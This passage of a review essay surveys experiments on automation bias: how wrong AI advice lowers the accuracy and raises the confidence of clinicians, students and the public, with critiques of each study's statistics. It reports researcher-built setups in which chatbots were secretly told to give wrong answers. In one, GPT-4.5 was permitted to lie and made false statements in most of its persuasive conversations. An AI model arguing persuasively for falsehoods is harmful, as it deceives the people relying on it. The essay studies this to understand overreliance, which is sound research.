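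On these figures, clinicians benefit overall from the predictions if fewer than about one in five is biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). But the loss from each piece of wrong advice could be greater than 11.3 points, because a biased model may still be right about some of a patient's three possible diagnoses.

About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. Accuracy on the biased cases was 63.9% with heatmaps, only 2.3 points higher than without them. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so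 the heatmaps may have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI could be biased by patient demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports larger losses and measures omission and commission errors in the same task. In the experiment, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, each with one drug on the list that was clearly unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software did no checking, and the students knew this. For another three, it flagged the unsafe drug. For the last three, it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students had a drug reference and were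 told to check every alert against it.

| Software | Missed the unsafe drug | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts increased omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9 points compared with no checking. Interruptions and longer drug lists had no detectable effect on either type of error.

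The omission result is valuable because the simulator research included little direct replication of that effect. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a missing alert, because whenever the software missed the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alarm about another one. A student who removed the flagged drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking, so a missing alert alone might cause fewer errors.

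Correct alerts also helped a great deal. If all errors count equally and students react the same way at other error rates, the software does more good than harm once it is right for about two-thirds of patients. If only missed unsafe drugs count, it needs to be right for 41%. In the experiment it was right for half, although the students had heard that testing showed the alerts were "highly accurate". Some of their trust was therefore reasonable, but they had also been told to check, and the reference would have exposed the errors.

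Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of why people miss what a machine does not flag. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also fixated on these cases less often and for less time, which is consistent with weak automation bias, the failure to look at the evidence.

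### Experts who answer before they see the advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully the pathology experiment that produced the 7% automation bias rate. In the experiment, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with figures from a working AI model. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

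The 7% looks small partly because Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate per piece of wrong advice must be higher. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images. If its estimates were on the wrong side of 25% for all the others, experts made a harmful switch in about 14% of the cases with wrong advice. If its estimates were on the wrong side for only a fifth of all the images, the rate was 34%. The same caution applies to the 6 to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues quote for comparison from Goddard's 2012 review.

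Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

The AI improved the estimates on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the estimates after these switches were further from the truth with the limit (27.8 points off) than without it (19.4).

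The largest collection of such experiments, *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), suggests that clinicians ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. It covers over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. In most of these settings, the researchers set the AI's accuracy at about 80%. Some of the readings may also have been used for Campagner and colleagues' index of influence, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation.

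Across the six settings studied by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians gave up a right answer on average roughly 15 to 20% of the time when the AI contradicted it. This estimate comes from an index that compares how often clinicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. A score of zero means they did each equally often, and a negative score means they kept it more often. The average score was −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table of results. Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias "negligible" in all six settings, but that word seems too weak for an effect of this size.

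The opposite error was more frequent. When clinicians began with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they kept their own answer nearly two-thirds of the time. The spinal X-rays were the exception, where the specialists usually accepted the correction, but there were only seven of them. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2 points in the abstract and 3.5 points in the pooled analysis.

### The losses on one scale

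The table shows how far wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided baseline, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, no heatmaps | 231 clinicians | Half (biased model) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 11.3 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with heatmaps | 226 clinicians | Half (biased model) | 73.0% | 63.9% | 9.1 |
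| Lyell and colleagues, unsafe drug not flagged | 120 students | Half | 50.9% | 22.2% | 28.7 |
| Lyell and colleagues, safe drug flagged | 120 students | Half | 92.6% | 35.7% | 56.9 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Up to about half | Not reported for these cases | Not reported | 14 or more (estimate) |
| Cabitza and colleagues | Over 300 professionals | About a fifth | Not reported for these cases | Not reported | At most about 20 (estimate) |
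| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | No baseline | 19.8 to 45.5% | Unknown |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Half, in one group | No baseline | About 57 to 62% (estimate) | Unknown |

The estimate for Cabitza and colleagues is an upper limit because wrong advice can lower accuracy only in cases that clinicians first got right. If their first answers were right in 70% of the cases where the AI was wrong, accuracy would fall by about 10 to 14 percentage points, close to Jabbour's figure.

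Percentage points also obscure a pattern, because Lyell's students had far more right answers to lose on the safe drugs than on the unsafe ones. They lost 61% of the answers they would otherwise have got right on the safe drugs, and 56% on the unsafe ones. Jabbour's clinicians without heatmaps lost 15% by the same measure, close to the 15 to 20% in the six diagnostic settings. The results therefore seem to form two clusters, and the one with the larger losses comes from students using prescribing software.

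Inexperience may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Removing a flagged drug looks like the cautious choice, and a student who wanted to keep it had to give a reason for overriding the alert. The professionals in the diagnostic settings had already committed to an answer, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

### Does expertise protect?

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones after a wrong suggestion. This could mean that they were harder to mislead, or only that they were better at reading mammograms. Suppose that, working alone, inexperienced radiologists would have got 40% of these cases right and very experienced ones 66%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by 20 points. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no baseline for radiologists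 working alone.

Dratsch and colleagues also measured how strongly wrong suggestions raised the ratings towards a more suspicious category. The average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. This is better evidence that experience reduces the influence of bad advice, although it still partly reflects reading skill. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in themselves. They gave their own skill a median rating of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy a 9, so deferring to the AI would have seemed sensible to them.

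In the pathology experiment, too, more experienced participants relied less on the advice. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.51. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience, so experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five. Only two of the 28 participants had fewer than five years' experience. The score also doesn't separate good advice from bad, so it can't show whether the more experienced participants were better at telling them apart.

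Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, did separate trainees from fully trained clinicians. They had 21 clinicians assess written cases of possible autism, some of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7%, which works out to none out of four answers and four out of six. These ten answers are too few to be decisive (p = 0.08 on an exact test). When the software was right, the trainees did better than the trained clinicians, with 11 of 16 correct compared with 9 of 16.

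These results suggest that experience makes clinicians follow advice less, whether it is right or wrong. This reduces both the harm from a poor system and the benefit from a good one. Experienced people can still be misled, as the very experienced radiologists and the airline pilots given the false fire warning were.

Training in AI is a different kind of expertise, and the evidence on it is weaker. Qazi and colleagues reasonably conclude that even AI-trained physicians are vulnerable, but every participant had the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it made them less vulnerable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 similarly trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when cues about accuracy accompanied the advice, so the training still left room for improvement.

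### Few readers, many cases and simulated errors

Specialists are hard to recruit, so many of these experiments have a few people judge many cases. The resulting thousands of readings can give a false impression of precision. If all readers judge the same cases, the uncertainty in an average result has three parts:

variance of the average = (variation between readers ÷ number of readers) + (variation between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variation ÷ number of readings)

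Adding more cases shrinks the last two parts but not the first. The knee MRI experiment in *Calibrating Reliance*, for example, had 12 radiologists and 120 cases, or up to 1,440 readings. When the AI disagreed with the radiologists, they switched to its answer 13% of the time, with a published confidence interval of 12 to 15%. But Cabitza and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.75 between answers from the same person. With the usual correction for such a correlation, 1,440 readings carry about as much information as 16 independent ones (1,440 ÷ (1 + 119 × 0.75)), and the interval would run from near zero to about 30%. A correlation of 0.75 may be too high, but the published interval is too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general.

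The mammography experiment has the same problem with its most experienced readers. There were only five, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval around their mean of 45.5% is about 34 to 57%. That interval accounts for variation among readers but not among mammograms, and only 11 or 12 mammograms had wrong suggestions. Jabbour's experiment instead had hundreds of clinicians, who each saw three biased predictions. Its average is a much more reliable estimate for similar clinicians, but it covers one medical problem and a few deliberately built biases.

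Researchers who simulate the AI choose how often its advice is wrong and on which cases, and both choices affect the result. In several of these experiments, half of the advice was wrong, which could make participants more suspicious than they would be of a system that rarely fails. People and real systems often fail on the same cases, so simulated errors scattered over easy cases can exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. Simulated errors can also understate the harm if they are so crude that clinicians spot them more easily than real ones.

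Using a real model avoids these problems but gives researchers less control. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 student and qualified radiographers with a model that had performed well in the laboratory. On 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital, it was right only 12 times. Its feedback generally improved the radiographers' accuracy, but not when it was wrong, nor among students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Each person judged only three examinations, and all the evidence about wrong advice comes from the nine that the model misread.

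## Experiments with chatbots and members of the public

In most of the medical experiments, clinicians received advice whether they wanted it or not. Members of the public usually decide when to ask a chatbot, and often ask because they don't know the answer. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, with hundreds or thousands of participants instead of a few dozen, tested what such people do when the chatbot is wrong.

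Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person answering one question). They adapted puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was available beside each puzzle, and participants could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Anyone could find evidence against a wrong answer by working through the puzzle.

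In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot answered correctly 45.8% of the time. The 238 people who had it answered correctly 71.0% of the time when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Their main effect size is a Cohen's h (a standardised difference between two percentages) of 0.81. Like the mammography figures, it compares right advice with wrong advice. The drop from no advice to wrong advice is 0.30 on the same scale.

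### Who opens the chat

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants opened the chat in about 53% of the trials in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer, and in those trials they followed the answer 79.8% of the time. People who distrust AI or are already sure of their answer are likely to leave the chat closed, and the 79.8% figure excludes trials in which they do. Shaw and Nave found that participants with more trust in AI opened the chat more often.

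People opened the chat and followed its advice in about 42% of all trials with wrong advice (0.528 × 0.798). Even this figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give on their own. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" anyway still counts as having followed the chatbot.

Comparing the whole groups avoids both problems, because people were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, all of the loss came from the 53% of trials in which they opened it, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points per consultation. The assumption seems sound, since people in the second experiment who opened the chat once or never were about as accurate as people answering without it. By the same calculation, right advice raised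 accuracy by about 46 points per consultation.

The label "cognitive surrender" goes beyond these results, because Shaw and Nave apply it whenever someone opens the chat and adopts a wrong answer, even though that person could have checked the reasoning and found it convincing. Participants also had no reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time, so some deference was reasonable. Their confidence is harder to defend, since access to the chatbot raised it from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy across right and wrong advice rose by only about 5 points.

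In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Rosbach's pathology experiment had a similar result.

### Fewer people answer "I don't know"

A wrong answer from an AI can do less harm if people are free not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure this. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Four of the experiments were preregistered, and one repeated the first. Participants were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong.

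In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically rather than on request, which removed the selection problem. When no money was at stake, the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

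Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. One of the three also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Someone who can't remember a turtle's colour but expects a chatbot to know it has a reason to stop answering "I don't know". Participants also had nothing to lose by guessing when no money was at stake.

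The loss of correct answers is stronger evidence of overreliance, because some people must have given up answers they would have got right. But they had only their own memory of a film to check the advice against, so much of this is overreliance judged by outcome and not clearly automation bias. The questions were also ones that this particular model tended to get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered them correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one.

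### When correcting an error takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed participants on-screen evidence that contradicted the AI's wrong answers. In their preregistered experiment, 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had written themselves, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. Half the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

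People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, than those who only had to tick a box. The abstract includes the increase in missed errors but not the decrease in correct figures rejected. Accuracy was 68% for those who had to enter a value and 66% for those who ticked a box, and a regression analysis showed no difference. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to reject figures, but no worse overall at judging them. Whether that does harm depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct figure.

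How often people caught an error depended mostly on its type. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Missing either of the first two types comes close to the definition of automation bias, because the right number was in the table in front of them. But everyone saw an AI figure, so there is no baseline for how people do without one.

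About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI followed wrong advice more often. Sceptics may differ in other ways, so neither result shows that scepticism itself protects people.

### Paying people to be right

Participants in experiments usually have little to lose by accepting bad advice, so researchers have tested whether money makes them more careful. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and was told after each puzzle whether its answer was right. Among participants who opened the chat, this group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the control group. It also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%).

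Shaw and Nave conclude that financial incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. However, participants who received them also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot, with 64.2% answering correctly against 42.4% of the control group. Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 45.5% and 30.7% respectively, so both groups lost just under three in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The incentives and feedback improved performance on the puzzles, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice. Each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect. It also did not test the incentives and feedback separately.

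Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money alone in three experiments, in which some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the two experiments where consulting the AI was optional, these participants consulted it on an average of 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 when no money was at stake. Money raised accuracy with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%, but raised unaided accuracy in only one of the three experiments. As a result, AI reduced the number of right answers by a little under half when money was at stake and by about two-thirds when it was not. This analysis was exploratory. The preregistered prediction, that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, was not supported in any of the three experiments.

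People remained far too willing to answer even with money at stake. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, people with AI were right 16% of the time and declined to answer 8% of the time, so they would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions. People without AI declined 41% of the time and would have lost about 3 cents.

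Bonuses also did not eliminate overreliance in two other studies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters could earn double pay by reaching 80% accuracy. When the model was wrong, the odds of a correct label were about two-thirds lower for raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments than for unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Raters who saw only search results and evidence showed no such loss. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful effect, although few participants may have expected to win it.

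### Learning whom to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments on how people learn whether an adviser is reliable. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

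In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The first two experiments also included a condition in which it was right half the time. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched answers. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

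| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after a model that had always been right | Switched after a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students), conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

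Students who got feedback relied much less on a model with a bad record, but the model's record made no detectable difference to students who got none. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it assigned feedback at random. Its groups were small, with 39 to 61 people each, so the true value of the 48% figure could plausibly be from about 34% to 62%, and the gap between 48% and 38% may be due to chance.

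The 67% reflects misplaced trust, because the model's fifth answer in the third experiment was always wrong and contradicted a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence. Without feedback, the good model persuaded only 38% of students. Feedback therefore protected students from a model that was usually wrong but made them more vulnerable to a rare error by one that was usually right.

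Switching answers may have been reasonable. In a pretest, people got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about, so listening to an adviser made sense. The third used answers that students felt sure of, but across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who had received feedback on the good model had also just seen it disagree with them twice and be right both times. Students who received no feedback did not know for certain that the bad model was "consistently wrong".

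In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback showed some ability to tell when the model was wrong. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was not. But they were no more cautious on the fifth question after resisting its false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable.

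Beck and colleagues found something similar in a task where the errors were visible. The first three AI figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how people judged the next seven. The researchers don't mention giving any feedback during the task.

A one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that gave only the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. Most of the model's influence therefore came from its arguments and not from the fact that an AI was giving the answer. Those arguments were unusually dishonest, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. AI advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake may be easier to resist.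 Jones and colleagues also offered no money for accuracy, which may have made their students easier to persuade.

### Which results recur

The most consistent finding is that wrong advice from an AI makes people miss questions they would have answered correctly alone. Three research groups found this by comparing accuracy with and without AI, using reasoning puzzles, film questions and the rating task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The losses on the first two tasks differ much less after adjusting for how often people consulted the AI. The table covers conditions without money at stake. Its last column assumes that the AI affected only the questions on which people consulted it, and that without it they would have been as accurate on those questions as on the rest.

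| Experiment | Questions on which people saw the AI's answer | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice | Right answers lost, all questions | Right answers lost where people saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first | 53% | 45.8% | 31.5% | 31% | 59% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third | 91% | 28% | 10% | 64% | 71% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, fourth | 88% | 28% | 11% | 61% | 69% |
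| Marcoccia and colleagues, fifth | 100% | 27% | 7% | 74% | 74% |

When people saw wrong advice on a question, they gave roughly 60 to 75% fewer right answers than they otherwise would have. That reduction is far larger than the 15% among Jabbour's hospital clinicians, and at or above the 56 to 61% among Lyell's medical students. It is encouraging that the two groups' results are similar, but both groups chose hard questions and plausible-sounding wrong answers. Easier questions or clumsier errors would probably produce smaller reductions.

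Two groups found that access to AI raises confidence much more than accuracy, and all four groups that rewarded accuracy still found substantial errors. Only Marcoccia and colleagues measured the fall in "I don't know" answers, although they found it five times. Only Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback, which they confirmed in a second sample of students from the same university. Marcoccia's work comes closest of these to an independent check on Shaw and Nave, but it used different questions and a different model.

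### Human advisers in the same conversations

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had some of them act as advisers. The AI adviser was now GPT-5, and everyone seeking advice received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65%. A perfect record made only the AI more persuasive. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

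In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people, against 50% for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues infer that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building gradually. The AI may have had this early advantage partly because it was arguing for the truth in most of those conversations.

This experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more because it is AI. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly that it was one. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own original answer. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. GPT-5 evidently argues about physics and probability more persuasively than a random stranger, but a human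 expert might have done as well.

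## Experiments that compare AI advice with human advice

In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI and the human advisers made different arguments, so the AI's greater influence may have come from its arguments. Other researchers give all participants identical advice but tell some that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from a person.

Comparing AI advice with human advice can separate a bias towards machines from a general tendency to follow advice, which a comparison with no advice can't do. Suppose that 30% of people get a case wrong on their own, 50% get it wrong after bad advice from a colleague, and 55% get it wrong after the same advice from an AI. The AI's advice raises the error rate by 25 points and the colleague's raises it by 20, so only 5 points reflect a bias towards machines. If people followed both sources equally, the extra errors would all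 come from how they take advice in general, and replacing the AI with an equally fallible colleague would not help.

Researchers who use this design often use the term "automation bias" only when people follow a machine's advice more than a person's. But under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, a driver who obeys her navigation app despite a "road closed" sign shows automation bias even if she would have obeyed a passenger too. A finding of no difference therefore means that the error is not specific to machines, but people may still miss the machine's mistakes.

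### Public-sector decisions in the Netherlands

In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision-making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people were more likely to stick to the algorithm's prediction than to the expert's. They found no evidence of this among the 605 participants in the first experiment, the 904 in the second or the 1,345 civil servants in the third.

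The samples were large enough to rule out a big difference but not a small one. If half of the participants saw each source and each participant made one yes-or-no choice, the first experiment could measure the difference to within about 8 percentage points, and the third to within about 5.

Their second hypothesis, "selective adherence", was that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, the source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, made no significant difference. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

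Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Shortly before the third experiment, the Dutch public learned that the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data. Civil servants may always have behaved differently from the public, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. Selective adherence appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it, so it remains an open question. The null result for automation bias is better supported, since all three experiments found it.

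### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, made the same comparison in a task with time pressure. Their preregistered experiment had about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft.

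In most of these rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for the human analyst when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Overall, the AI and the human analyst seem to have had almost exactly the same influence.

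One regression in the article appears to contradict this, with AI advice raising the switching rate by 4.5 percentage points, but it apparently counts rounds without advice as decisions not to switch. About 10,000 of the 90,160 rounds it covers had no advice, so nobody could switch in them. Including them lowers the rate with which AI advice is compared. Even if people had switched in exactly 23% of rounds for both sources, the regression would have shown a gap of 4.6 points (23 − 23 × 40,255 ÷ 50,257).

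Horowitz and Kahn's main claim is that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. They base this on the predicted rate of switching after AI advice, which was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% in the middle range and fell to 16% among those with the most. But these rates combine good switches with bad ones, so they don't measure overreliance. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

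The article also reports this curve only for AI advice. People who know a little about AI may be just as ready to take advice from a human analyst, in which case the curve would not be specific to automation.

### Military cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

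Neither the cadets nor the public distinguished much between AI and human advice. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human analyst, and the public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. (The article's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, so these figures are probably about half the true rates, but that should affect both sources alike.) Neither difference was statistically significant, and given the number of rounds, a true gap of more than about five points is unlikely. Cadets did respond to the adviser's description, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public switched about equally often for both.

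The two groups differed more in how they handled wrong advice from the AI. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The article also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be the errors divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Switching to a wrong answer in these rounds comes close to automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the evidence against the AI's answer was on the screen, although only for a few seconds.

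Kahn and colleagues don't report how often people followed wrong advice from the human analyst, which would show whether the errors were specific to AI. The similar overall switching rates suggest that they weren't, but those rates also include responses to correct advice.

Military education may explain the cadets' better results, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment for practice scores uses only five rounds per person, so it may not fully remove the effect of skill. The public also took part in 2022, in nine countries, whereas the cadets took part in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

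Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. They put this "algorithm aversion" at about 45% of rounds in both groups. But the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was presumably right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would be nearly every round in which the AI was right. Most of the cadets had probably agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

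### Aversion and appreciation

The aircraft experiments fit neither of two well-known claims about how people treat algorithms. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, while *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg et al., 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments measured different things. Dietvorst's participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Logg's participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after seeing advice from an algorithm or from other people. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than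 when they thought it came from people.

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they could adopt part of its advice without giving up their own view. Their preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment, and among people with forecasting experience. Both findings can therefore be true, since people may trust an unfamiliar algorithm more than an unfamiliar person but lose confidence in it once they see it fail, especially if they can rely on themselves instead.

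Later work provides stronger evidence that people turn away from algorithms more than from humans after bad advice than that they generally prefer either one. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) did not find that people used human advice more overall, but bad advice reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the AI adviser lost more influence after a mixed record than human advisers did. Neither the Dutch experiments nor the aircraft task showed a general preference for algorithms. Hou and Jung (2021) produced both appreciation and aversion just by changing how they described the human and the algorithm.

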